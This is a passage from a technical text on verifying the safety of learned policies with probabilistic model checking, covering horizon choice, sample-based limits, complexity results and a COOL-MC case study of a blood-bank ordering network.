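This chain is unusually easy to extrapolate because it keeps returning to "normal" and nothing in it wears out. The risk per step stays at about one in a million, and the probability of a bad event within k steps is close to 1 − e^(−k/1,001,000). Many environment models contain something that runs down or builds up, such as fuel or a queue, so a result for 1,000 steps cannot simply be scaled up to a million. One can split a long horizon into blocks and add up their failure probabilities, but because each block starts wherever the last one ended, the sum has to use the worst starting state other than "bad". In the three-state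 chain, that state is "strained", which has a failure probability of about 0.002 over a block of 1,000 steps. Adding up a thousand blocks gives an upper bound of 2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The last row of the table is 1 because the chain can always get back to "bad". In a finite chain, an execution has a positive probability of avoiding "bad" forever only if it can reach a set of good states that it cannot leave. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a similar result for systems with continuous states and random disturbances. Under mild conditions, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a "robust invariant set", which no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a set,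 a policy that fails once in a billion steps and one that fails every other step both have an eventual failure probability of 1.

An unlimited horizon best suits executions that end on their own, like those of Gross's taxi, because nobody has to guess how long they will take. If an execution is certain to end, one can also estimate when. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses an "effective horizon" of at most |S|/p_T steps, where |S| is the number of states and p_T is the lowest probability, from any state, of reaching the target within |S| steps. With 50 states and p_T = 0.5, the bound is 100 steps. A fixed k is right for an agent that someone will stop, reset or inspect at a known time. The long-run frequency suits agents with no such time, provided that a single failure is tolerable.

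### Many executions

A deployed policy usually has many executions, and their risks add up much as the risks of single steps do. Suppose each of N executions is bad with probability p, independently of the others. One execution is good with probability 1 − p and all of them are good with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one bad execution is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each execution independently has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of being bad, the probability of at least one bad execution is 0.632 for N = 1 million executions and 0.99995 for N = 10 million. The expected number of bad executions, Np, is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. To keep the probability of any bad execution among 10 million down to 1%, p would have to be about 10⁻⁹.

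Independence is a strong assumption for a learned policy. All copies have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Suppose the fleet completes a million executions a day. On one day in 10,000, a faulty map update reaches every copy, and each execution that day is bad with probability 0.01. On all other days nothing goes wrong. The probability that a given execution is bad is still 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, and the expected number of bad executions is one per day. But the probability of any bad execution on a given day is now 0.0001, compared with 0.632 under independence, and a day with a faulty update has about 10,000 bad executions. If failures were independent, the probability of ten or more on the same day would be about 10⁻⁷.

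Dependence can also make a failure more likely. Suppose a million copies wait in one queue each day, and the last in line always times out. For a copy with a random place in the queue, p is again 10⁻⁶, but a bad execution occurs every day.

The union bound covers all these cases because it holds however the executions depend on one another. It states that the probability of at least one bad execution is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, here Np. For a million executions, the bound is 0.001 when p = 10⁻⁹. When p = 10⁻⁶ it is 1, which rules out nothing, and the queue example shows that the true probability can be that high. So the bound is useful only when Np is well below 1. It also doesn't limit how many executions fail on the same day. With p = 10⁻⁹, all million could still fail together, though on average on no more than one day in a billion.

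The value of p also has to account for the shared cause. In the map example, an environment model without faulty map updates would give p = 0, so the union bound would also be 0.

### Why samples cannot settle an unlimited horizon

A model checker can compute the probability of eventual failure because the model lists every transition, but a tester with only a simulator or the real system has no such list. Suppose a policy ends up in a state called "idle". In one version of the environment, "idle" loops forever. In another, it leads to "bad" with probability 10⁻¹² at each step. The eventual failure probabilities are 0 and 1, yet a sample of a billion steps from the second version has a 0.999 probability of showing no exit. At 1,000 steps per second, the exit would take about 32 years to appear on average. A faster simulator would have the same problem if the exit probability were 10⁻¹⁸ per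 step. Over 1,000 steps, the failure probabilities of the two versions differ by only 10⁻⁹, so it hardly matters which version is correct.

The first formal results were about learning. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked how many samples a learner needs to find a policy that satisfies an LTL formula with nearly the highest possible probability. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires the learned policy to come within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that a learner can meet this standard in every environment if and only if the formula is "finitary", meaning that for some H, the first H steps of an execution always determine whether it satisfies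 the formula. F≤1000 bad is finitary, while F bad and G ¬bad are not.

Their proof rests on a pair of MDPs. In state g the agent has two actions. One leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second MDP swaps the two actions. The objective is to reach h eventually. Until the learner has seen an exit from g, it can only guess which action is right, and in at least one of the two MDPs it will be wrong at least half the time. All N samples miss the exit with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N, and keeping this at or below δ requires

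N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 trillion if p = 10⁻¹². Since the learner doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives. In their proof, an agent can stay in its starting state or move to a second state and remain there. The model has two versions, one where the second state has a small probability per step of moving to an unsafe state, and one where the starting state does. Staying in the starting state is safe in the first version but eventually fails with probability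 1 in the second. If the per-step probability is small enough, a learner will most likely see the same samples from both versions. No policy is close to the best in both, so the learner must do badly in at least one.

Checking a fixed policy faces the same obstacle as finding a good one, as Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. They consider whether a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate for this is a "ranking supermartingale", which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. In a finite MDP, one exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. Akshay and colleagues prove that no procedure can reliably check a proposed certificate from samples if the number of samples may depend only on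 the size of the MDP and the required confidence. In their three-state example, the only way out of a looping state has a tiny probability. Until that transition appears in the samples, a policy that reaches the target with probability 1 looks the same as one that can get stuck forever.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves a weaker guarantee, that a learner can converge to the best policy in the limit for all LTL objectives. Alur and colleagues had left open whether this was possible. This convergence comes with no bound on the number of samples, so evaluators can't use it to decide when to stop testing and approve the policy.

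### Assuming a smallest probability

The usual remedy is to assume that every nonzero transition probability is at least some known number p_min. Voloshin, Le and colleagues make this assumption in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) and remark that without it, even infinite data from a simulator would not be enough to verify an LTL formula.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses p_min to decide when to stop a simulation. Bounded properties don't need it, because each simulation can stop after a fixed number of steps. With an unlimited horizon, an execution that hasn't yet reached "bad" might still do so later. The algorithm therefore looks for a set of states that the execution seems unable to leave. If the set did have an exit, at least one of its states would lead out with probability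 p_min or more, and k visits to that state would all miss the exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k. For p_min = 0.01 and 500 visits to every state in the set, this bound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

An execution may pass through several sets that look like traps, and each one is another chance of a wrong verdict. The algorithm therefore demands more visits each time. For the i-th candidate the number is

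k_i = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min))

which limits the error for that candidate to δ/2^i. By the union bound, the total error is at most δ. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the first candidate needs about 530 visits to each state and every later one about 70 more. An earlier method fixed the length of the simulations in advance, and its bound grew exponentially with the number of states. In tests, Daca and colleagues' algorithm took 5.6 seconds on a model with 68 million states, for which exact computation ran out of time. On an artificial chain with only 39 states and many false traps, it was their algorithm that ran out of time, while exact computation took two seconds.

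How much this helps with rare failures depends on p_min. The smallest probability in the three-state chain is 0.001, so ruling out an exit from "normal" and "strained" with 99% confidence would take about 4,600 visits to each. "Strained" comes up once in a thousand steps, so this would take about 4.6 million steps, enough to see a bad event with 99% probability. If p_min were 10⁻¹², the number of visits would again be in the trillions. If someone assumed a p_min of 0.01 and the real exit had a probability of 10⁻¹², the algorithm would almost certainly report a trap where there is none.

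Many learned policies sample their actions and give every action at least a tiny probability. These probabilities become factors in the transition probabilities of the induced chain, so a p_min that is correct for the MDP can be far too high for the chain. A policy that picks one action per state avoids this problem.

If p_min is known, certificates of the kind Akshay and colleagues study can also be learned, but the worst-case number of samples grows exponentially with the distance to the target. If the shortest route to the target takes at most D steps, the expected time to reach it can be as high as D/p_min^D, which is 50 billion steps for D = 5 and p_min = 0.01. This bound is probably too pessimistic for most models. In their experiments on seven MDPs, a certificate computed on an approximate model was always valid on the true model, even in the three cases where their theory could not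 guarantee it.

Wu and colleagues instead assume that the equations of motion and the full range of possible disturbances are known, but not how likely each disturbance is. This is enough to compute a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no disturbance within the range can push the system out of. They then use samples to certify that the system reaches this set within a fixed number of steps and stays safe on the way. Because the system stays in the set after that, finitely many samples support a guarantee for all time. The weak point is the assumed range, because a single disturbance outside it could invalidate the guarantee.

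### What a finite log can show

The log of a deployed agent is also a finite sample, and whether it can confirm or refute a property depends on the formula. One bad event refutes G ¬bad for that execution, whatever happens afterwards, but a log without a bad event cannot confirm it, however long the log is. A log can confirm F done if the agent finishes, but it cannot show that the agent never will. No log of an ongoing execution can confirm or refute F G (error ∧ ¬repair), which describes an error that is never repaired. Nor can a log confirm or refute a claim about a frequency over an endless execution, because a finite number of steps has no effect on the limit. A property with a horizon of k steps can always be decided after k steps, and often earlier.

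Finite-trace semantics treats the last entry in a log as the end of the execution, so every formula is either true or false on the log. Antonelli and colleagues point out that such a semantics needs explicit rules for the final position. In the usual version, X φ is false there because there is no next step. A log that ends with a query therefore violates G (query → X response), even if the response arrived a moment later. G ¬bad is true of any log without a bad event, and F G ¬bad, "from some point on, never bad", is true whenever the last state is not bad. These truth values are correct if the task has ended, but the next entry can change them if the agent is still running.

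One execution also can't establish whether the policy meets its requirement. A bad event in the log proves that the policy's failure probability is above zero, but P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 bad ] allows some bad executions. A log without bad events is only weak evidence that the failure probability is low, since the three-state chain has a 37% chance of running for a million steps without one.

### Setting k

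In practice, most agents eventually get a reset or an inspection. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a fixed finite duration is enough for many applications, such as robotics, and avoids the impossibility results. The duration should depend on how people will use the agent. For example, each robot in a fleet of 500 warehouse robots might make one decision per second and 30 trips a day of up to 20 minutes, starting from a dock. Engineers review the fleet every 90 days, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of any collision between reviews.

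1. Find the longest stretch that a robot runs without a reset and convert it into steps. A 20-minute trip gives k = 1,200.
2. Count the executions of the whole fleet between reviews. Here N = 500 × 30 × 90 = 1,350,000.
3. Divide the accepted probability by N, which by the union bound is safe even if the robots' failures are related. The result is p = 0.01/1,350,000, or about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹.
4. Check P≤p [ F≤k collision ] with these values.

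If the robots behaved like the three-state chain, with the "bad" state representing a collision, each trip would end in a collision with probability 0.0012. That is about 160,000 times the limit, and the fleet would have about 1,600 collisions between reviews.

Returning to the dock counts as a reset only if it puts the robot back into a starting state that the model covers. If the robot keeps a memory of earlier trips, or if its wheels wear down, the execution continues until the next review. For a robot that runs around the clock, k is then 7,776,000 steps, N is 500 and p is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the length is uncertain, it is better to choose k too large, because the probability of a collision within k steps never decreases as k grows, so a pass also covers every shorter horizon. But bounds for neural networks often become looser over long horizons, so a k that is far too large can make a safe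 policy impossible to verify.

The time between reviews needs a margin too. If a review comes a month late, the fleet makes a third more trips than the calculation allowed for. Risk also adds up even with regular reviews, and 1% per quarter can reach 20% over five years. An operator who wants to stay within 1% over all five years has to include all 20 quarters in N, which lowers the limit per trip to 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

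## How much computation a check needs

Some of these properties take a fraction of a second to check on a model with a million states. Others can require more time or memory than any computer could provide, even on a model that fits on one page, and for a few no algorithm exists. Complexity theory describes how the worst-case time or memory a problem requires grows with the length of the input. In verification, the input consists of the model, the property and every number in them, so a long formula or a large threshold can increase the computation as much as a large model does.

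The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

### Markov chains written out in full

The easiest case is an explicit Markov chain, one that lists every state and transition. To find the probability of ever reaching "bad", a model checker sets up one equation for each state s,

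x(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

with x = 1 in the bad states and x = 0 in the states that cannot reach one. Ordinary elimination solves n such equations in roughly n³ operations. As Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016), in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, point out, reachability, PCTL and expected total costs all have polynomial-time algorithms on explicit chains.

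Nesting in a PCTL formula adds little computation, because the model checker works from the inside out. For the earlier example P≤0.01 [ F≤10 P≥0.001 [ X bad ] ], it first marks "strained", the only state where the inner formula is true, and then computes the probability of reaching that state within ten steps. A step limit of k takes k rounds, each updating every state's probability once.

Checking an LTL formula takes more computation, and the amount depends on whether the policy is fixed. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) gives the standard results. With a fixed policy, the model is a Markov chain, and the paper's algorithm takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is also in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and this upper bound matches the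 known lower bound. For an MDP, where the answer has to cover every possible policy, the time is polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. That problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can remove the second exponent.

For a formula of length 10, an exponential factor could be 2¹⁰, about a thousand, while a doubly exponential factor could be 2^(2¹⁰), about 10³⁰⁸. Checking the Markov chain induced by the learned policy avoids the doubly exponential factor.

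Safety formulas used in practice rarely come near either figure. The usual method, which Forejt and Krčál outline, translates the formula into a Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an execution state by state and tracks what the formula depends on. The model checker then combines the automaton with the model. For G ¬bad, the automaton needs only two states, "no bad event yet" and "violated". Even a long formula can have a small automaton. For the nested LTL formula for "at least 1,000 bad events", the general bound is extremely large, but an automaton that counts to 1,000 has only 1,001 states.

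### Large thresholds in short inputs

Adding the counter for "three or more bad events" to the three-state chain gives 3 × 4 = 12 states, one of them unreachable. With a threshold of 2⁴⁰, the same construction gives 3 × (2⁴⁰ + 1) states, or about 3.3 × 10¹². Yet the threshold takes only 41 binary digits to write, and each digit added to the input roughly doubles the number of states.

An algorithm is "pseudo-polynomial" if its running time is polynomial in the value of a number but exponential in the number of its digits. Such an algorithm works well for small thresholds, such as a limit on collisions. Properties that limit time, energy or money can have large thresholds. If the model measures time in nanoseconds, a threshold of 2⁴⁰ is about 18 minutes, slightly less than one trip of a warehouse robot. The same limit needs about 3.3 million states if the model uses milliseconds, and about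 3,300 if it uses seconds.

Coarser time units can make an otherwise infeasible check easy. If the modeller rounds the duration of every step up and the time limit down, the result never understates the probability of exceeding the limit. But it may greatly overstate that probability. When the unit is a millisecond, for example, a step that takes 0.2 milliseconds counts as five times its real length.

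A check on a plain count of bad events sometimes needs no counter. Suppose executions end on their own, the first bad event has probability u, and after each bad event there is a probability r of another before the end. The probability of at least m bad events is then u · r^(m−1). With u = 0.001 and r = 0.2, the probability of three or more is 0.00004. If there are several bad states, r becomes a matrix, and repeated squaring computes its powers quickly. About 40 squarings reach the power 2⁴⁰. Repeatedly squaring the transition matrix also speeds up the calculation for a long step limit.

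Exact fractions can double in length with every squaring, so after 40 squarings the result could have trillions of digits. Rounding keeps the numbers short but introduces a small error. Deciding whether the exact result exceeds a limit is a special case of a problem about powers of integer matrices, and Haase and colleagues report that its precise complexity is open.

### Staying within a budget

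*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies the general version of this problem. In its models, every transition has a non-negative integer cost, written in binary, and every execution reaches a final state with probability 1. The "cost problem" is to decide whether the total cost satisfies a given condition with probability at least τ. The condition can be a single limit, "at most B", or a combination of limits with "and", "or" and "not". If every move into "bad" costs 1 and all other moves cost 0, the total cost is the number of bad events.

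A very small permitted failure probability does not make the problem harder. Haase and Kiefer show how to reduce any threshold τ to one half. For τ = 0.999999, which allows one failure in a million, their construction adds a new starting state that leads straight to a violation with probability 0.4999995 and otherwise enters the original chain. The new chain meets the condition with probability at least one half if and only if the original meets it with probability at least 0.999999. A procedure that decides the cost problem can also approximate the probability by binary search. After i calls to the procedure, the absolute error is at most 2⁻ⁱ. For a failure probability of one in a million, 27 calls bring the relative error below 1%.

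#### Chains without cycles

The cost problem is PP-complete for acyclic chains, in which no execution returns to an earlier state. A problem is in PP if some randomised polynomial-time program answers "yes" with probability at least one half if and only if "yes" is correct. For the cost problem, one such program simulates the chain once, adds up the costs and answers "yes" if the total meets the condition.

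Simulation is still an impractical way to decide the problem, because the true probability may differ from one half by as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and no feasible number of runs could detect that. PP includes all of NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check, so PP-hardness is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The difficulty comes from adding up many different costs. Suppose a chain has 40 stages, and stage i adds a cost kᵢ with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The probability that the total stays within B is the number of subsets of the 40 costs whose sum is at most B, divided by 2⁴⁰. When the costs are large and unrelated, nearly all of the trillion or so subsets may have different sums. If every cost is 1, there are only 41 possible totals, and the calculation is easy.

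A limit on the number of bad events can be checked in polynomial time if the chain is acyclic, because an execution cannot contain more bad events than there are states, which keeps the counter small. The same is true for a fixed horizon of k steps, as long as k is manageable. The PP-hardness is a concern only when failures have different weights, such as repair costs in cents.

#### Chains with cycles

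When the chain has cycles, Haase and Kiefer show that the cost problem is in PSPACE. A simulation needs to store only the current state and the running total, and a total of up to 2⁴⁰ fits into 41 bits. They also prove that the problem is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit has a positive output. The circuit starts from 0 and 1 and uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Even a small circuit can produce a number too long to write out and compare. For example, starting from 1 + 1 and squaring 40 times gives a number with more than a trillion binary digits.

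The proof builds a chain that imitates the circuit. For an addition, the chain branches into the parts that represent the two inputs. For a multiplication, it passes through those parts one after the other, which can create cycles.

Haase and Kiefer left open whether PSPACE was the best possible upper bound. Two years later, with Markus Lohrey, they lowered the bound to the counting hierarchy, a series of classes built on PP in which each level can use the level below as a subroutine. The counting hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, and most experts believe it is strictly smaller, so the cost problem for chains is probably not PSPACE-hard. Two executions have the same total cost and the same probability if each transition occurs as many times in one as in the other, so the proof only has to count the executions for each combination of transition frequencies. A theorem about closed routes through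 a graph gives a formula for that number. The problem is still hard for PP, so the new bound does not provide a practical speed-up.

#### Models with choices

For MDPs, the cost problem is to decide whether some policy meets the condition with the required probability. Haase and Kiefer prove that this is PSPACE-complete for acyclic MDPs and complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, for general MDPs. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only widely believed for problems complete for NP, PP or PSPACE. The results are the same if every policy has to meet the condition. However, the EXP-hardness proof for general MDPs uses combined conditions, and Haase and Kiefer leave open whether a single limit of "at most B" is easier.

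Choices make the problem harder because the best action can depend on what the agent has already spent. In one of Haase and Kiefer's examples, an agent has a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that always costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. After spending 1, it should choose the certain action, for a total of 4. After spending 3, the certain action would break the budget, so it should gamble. This policy stays within budget with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a policy that ignores the running total.

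A model checker that looks for the best possible policy has to include policies whose choices depend on the running total, but when the policy is already trained, it only has to check the choices the network makes.

#### Finding the limit instead of checking it

Haase and Kiefer also consider "quantile queries", in which the user fixes the probability and the computer finds the smallest sufficient budget. A quantile query on the time until the first bad event can find the longest horizon for which the failure probability stays below a given limit. For the three-state chain and a limit of 0.001, that horizon is about 1,000 steps.

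Binary search answers such a query with repeated yes-or-no checks. It needs a starting range, and Haase and Kiefer prove that a sufficient budget is

B = k_max · ⌈ |Q| · ( −ln(1 − τ) / p_min^|Q| + 1 ) ⌉

where k_max is the largest cost of a single step, |Q| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With k_max = 1, |Q| = 3, p_min = 0.001 and τ = 0.001, this is about three million steps. The bound is about 3,000 times too high, but since each check halves the range, 22 checks are enough.

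Penalising only the outcomes below a threshold makes a check much harder to compute than penalising variance. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) compares several such penalties. On a Markov chain, checking the expected reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance against a limit takes polynomial time. If the penalty applies only to outcomes below a fixed threshold, the problem is PP-hard even for acyclic chains, although a pseudo-polynomial algorithm exists. Someone checking for rare failures cares about the worst outcomes, and so has to accept the harder problem or measure rewards in coarse units, which keep the numbers small enough for that algorithm.

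### Frequencies and undecidable problems

Some problems about frequency properties are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however much time it has. The best-known example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any execution could satisfy a given formula, for Frequency LTL with its unrestricted "until" operator.

The proof relies on being able to test whether two numbers are equal. If at least half of the positions in a stretch are a's and at least half are not, exactly half are a's. A formula can therefore use frequencies to compare two counts of any size, which lets it describe a correct computation of a two-counter machine, a simple program that can increase, decrease and test two counters. These machines can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever reaches its final instruction.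 An algorithm for satisfiability could decide this, so no such algorithm exists.

The original 2012 proof had a flaw, which Bollig and colleagues repaired in their erratum. In *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020) proved that satisfiability and model checking are also undecidable for much weaker logics, even for finite executions. One of these logics has only "eventually" and an operator for "at least half of the earlier positions". Another replaces the majority operator with one that picks out the most frequent label so far. Restricting the use of negation with these operators makes both problems decidable, even when the logic includes the rest of LTL.

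Forejt and Krčál note that the undecidability of "frequency until" carries over easily to probabilistic systems. A Markov chain can be built that produces every finite sequence of labels with positive probability before it stops. In this chain, a formula about finite executions has positive probability exactly when some execution satisfies it, so computing the probability would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Fixing the horizon makes the problem decidable, because the counts can then take only finitely many values.

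#### Long-run frequencies

The operator G^p, which limits a frequency over an endless execution, is much better behaved. On Markov chains, Forejt and Krčál prove that it is no harder than ordinary LTL. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the groups of states that an execution can never leave, and compute the long-run share of time spent in each of their states.
2. For each of these states, compute the probability that the inner formula φ holds from there.
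3. Average these probabilities within each group, weighted by the shares of time, and label the group if the average is at least p.
4. Replace G^p φ by "eventually reach a labelled group", and repeat until no frequency operators are left.

The earlier policy has one mode that never fails and one that fails on one step in a thousand. Their weighted averages for ¬bad are 1 and 0.999. With p = 0.999999, only the mode that never fails gets a label, so the answer is the probability of settling into that mode, which is also 0.999.

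This works because the average over a group does not depend on how the execution reached it. "Frequency until" depends on the exact counts at a particular moment, and these counts can grow without limit.

Finding the best policy in an MDP is harder still, because the policy may need infinite memory. Forejt and Krčál give the example of a network service that must go offline for maintenance infinitely often but still answer queries with a long-run frequency of 1. It can do both only if the intervals between maintenance keep growing, which requires an unbounded counter. They solve the problem for formulas in which every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to labels. Forejt and colleagues allow any frequency bound as long as no "until" occurs inside a "globally" operator. Both algorithms run in doubly exponential time, as for ordinary LTL. The problem for the full logic was still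 open in 2015. A trained policy with finite memory in a finite environment model produces a finite chain, so the simpler algorithm for chains is enough.

### Counting executions

The computation needed to check a limit on the number of distinct executions depends heavily on the method. Ordinary HyperLTL can express "at most n executions" as a statement about every choice of n + 1 executions. The standard algorithm then follows all n + 1 executions at once, using a copy of the system for each. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that this takes time exponential in n, and that a lower limit, "at least n", takes doubly exponential time. For a system with three states and n = 1,000, the copies have 3¹⁰⁰¹ combinations of states, a number with 478 digits.

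Their own algorithm follows a single extra execution and counts how many versions of it satisfy the formula. It needs memory logarithmic in n (counting to 1,000 takes ten bits) and polynomial in the size of the system. For example, an upper limit of c bits on information leaks allows 2^c distinguishable outputs. Checking a ten-bit limit with the standard method would require 1,025 copies of the system, and each further bit would almost double that number.

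### What a learned policy adds

The results for explicit models assume someone has already listed the states. Usually a model describes its states through variables, and the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Suppose the warehouse model has a floor of 100 by 100 cells and stores the robot's cell, one of four headings, a battery level from 0 to 100 and whether the robot carries a load. That makes 8.08 million states. Adding the cell of a second robot takes one more line in the model and raises the total to 80.8 billion. Adding a third robot's cell raises it to 808 trillion. This growth is known as state-space explosion.

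A language that describes models through variables can include a counter written in binary, so it can express the cost problem as plain reachability. Even reachability, the simplest check, is therefore at least as hard as the cost problem. For MDPs described this way, no algorithm can check reachability in polynomial time on every model.

A model checker also has to run the neural network once in every reachable state to build the induced chain, because the chain's transition probabilities depend on the network's output. If one run takes a tenth of a millisecond, 8.08 million states take 13 minutes, 80.8 billion take three months, and 808 trillion take more than 2,500 years.

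A network can also destroy regularities that keep the model small. Model checkers often store a large set of states as one short description, such as "all states with a battery level below 20". A handwritten rule like "return to the dock if the battery is below 20" preserves such descriptions. A trained network may output different actions in two neighbouring states for no apparent reason, which can force the model checker to store them separately.

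Formal verification proves something about the network for a whole region of inputs at once. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether any input in a given region makes such a network choose a forbidden action is NP-complete. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Counting the inputs that lead to the forbidden action is harder still.

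A fixed policy often reaches only a small part of the MDP. A robot that always takes the same aisle never visits most of the floor, so the model checker can leave out the states it never reaches. But if the policy samples its actions and gives each one a positive probability, it reaches every state that any policy could reach, and the checker can't leave any of them out. A policy with memory can also make the Markov chain larger than the MDP, since the contents of the memory become part of the state.

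### Worst cases and real models

Complexity results describe the hardest inputs of a given length, and practical models are often much easier. Haase and colleagues note that PRISM and MRMC, another model checker, handle large Markov chains efficiently. Haase and Kiefer mention earlier tools for quantile queries that performed well in experiments despite taking exponential time in the worst case.

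Practical questions rarely need an exact comparison between a policy's failure probability and the limit. In the hardest cases, the two can be extremely close. But if the failure probability is 0.0004 and the limit is 0.001, a calculation accurate to ten decimal places is enough to show that the policy is within the limit. When the two are too close for such a calculation to distinguish, an engineer would want a safer policy anyway.

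Even a polynomial-time algorithm is little use on a model with 808 trillion states. For learned policies, the number of reachable states is probably a more common obstacle than the problem's complexity class. The complexity class is mainly useful for deciding which parts of the problem to keep small.

| Property | Model | Complexity | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, PCTL, expected count | Explicit Markov chain | Polynomial time; a step limit k adds k rounds | The number of states is the main limit |
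| LTL | Markov chain | PSPACE-complete; linear in the chain, exponential in the formula | Long formulas can be expensive |
| LTL | MDP | Complete for doubly exponential time; polynomial in the MDP | Fix the policy before checking |
| Number of bad events | Acyclic Markov chain | Polynomial time | A counter in the model is enough |
| Total cost within a budget | Acyclic Markov chain | PP-complete | Use coarse units, rounded to the safe side |
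| Total cost within a budget | Any Markov chain | In the counting hierarchy; hard for PP and PosSLP | Practical for small budgets |
| Total cost within a budget | Acyclic MDP | PSPACE-complete | The best policy may depend on the running total |
| Total cost, combined conditions | Any MDP | EXP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| Frequency LTL with unrestricted "until" | Any execution, or a Markov chain | Undecidable | Set a fixed horizon or use a long-run frequency |
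| Long-run frequency (G^p) | Markov chain | Same as LTL | Practical for a fixed policy with finite memory |
| Long-run frequency (G^p) | MDP | Doubly exponential time for restricted formulas | The best policy may need infinite memory |
| At most n distinct executions | Finite system without probabilities | Memory logarithmic in n, polynomial in the system | Count executions instead of copying the system |
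| Reachability | MDP described by variables | EXP-hard | Remove variables or group states |

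## Exact checking of finite models

A fixed policy in a finite environment model gives a finite Markov chain, and reachability in an explicit chain is the easiest problem in the table above. COOL-MC does this check for neural networks. It runs the network in every reachable state to build the induced chain, and the model checker Storm then computes the failure probability. The three COOL-MC studies described here are demonstrations on small models. Dennis Gross wrote or co-wrote all of them, so they are not independent tests of the tool.

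### Building the chain

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the environment as an MDP.
2. Start in the initial state and run the network there to get its action.
3. Add the next states that this action can produce, with their probabilities from the MDP.
4. Do the same in each new state until no new states appear.
5. Label the bad states.
6. Compute the probability of reaching one.
7. Compare the result with the limit.

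COOL-MC reads MDPs in the PRISM language, where a model consists of variables and commands. For example, the command

[a0] s=0 → 0.7 : (s′=1) + 0.3 : (s′=2)

makes action a0 available when s is 0. The action leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3.

A second 2026 paper titled *COOL-MC* applies the procedure to a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire within five days. The state records the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and whether the next step is an order or a day's demand. The policy can order on weekdays, as long as the stock and the order together don't exceed 30 units, but not at weekends. Demand is random, and its average depends on the day of the week. The label "empty" marks states with no stock.

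Gross trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons on 25,000 simulated episodes. The network's induced chain has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, compared with about 1.7 million states and 20 million transitions in the full MDP. Storm returned 0.029 for P=? [ F≤200 empty ]. A day takes two steps, so the policy has a 2.9% chance of running out of stock within 100 days, which would satisfy a limit of 5%. But the best possible policy in the same model has a stockout probability of about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, so nearly all of the risk comes from the network's choices rather than the demand.

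The chain also contains behaviour that no practical simulation would show. The network first orders exactly 19 units after an average of 4 × 10⁸ steps, which is more than 500,000 years.

The 2.9% is not the probability of unmet demand, because the "empty" label doesn't cover every shortage. In this model, the next morning's delivery arrives in the same step in which the bank serves the day's demand. If patients need ten more units than the bank has, the state still doesn't count as "empty" as long as an order is on its way.

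Gross also asked how often the stock runs out without warning, using the query P=? [ stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty ]. The result was 0.015, from which he concludes that roughly half of all stockouts come without a low-stock warning. The true share may be higher. If the stock falls below five in the first week, recovers, and then drops from a safe level to zero in the tenth, the early dip makes the execution violate the "until" formula, even though the stockout in the tenth week came without warning.

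Gross explains that when a network chooses an action the MDP does not allow in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result applies to a deployed agent only if the agent handles such choices the same way.

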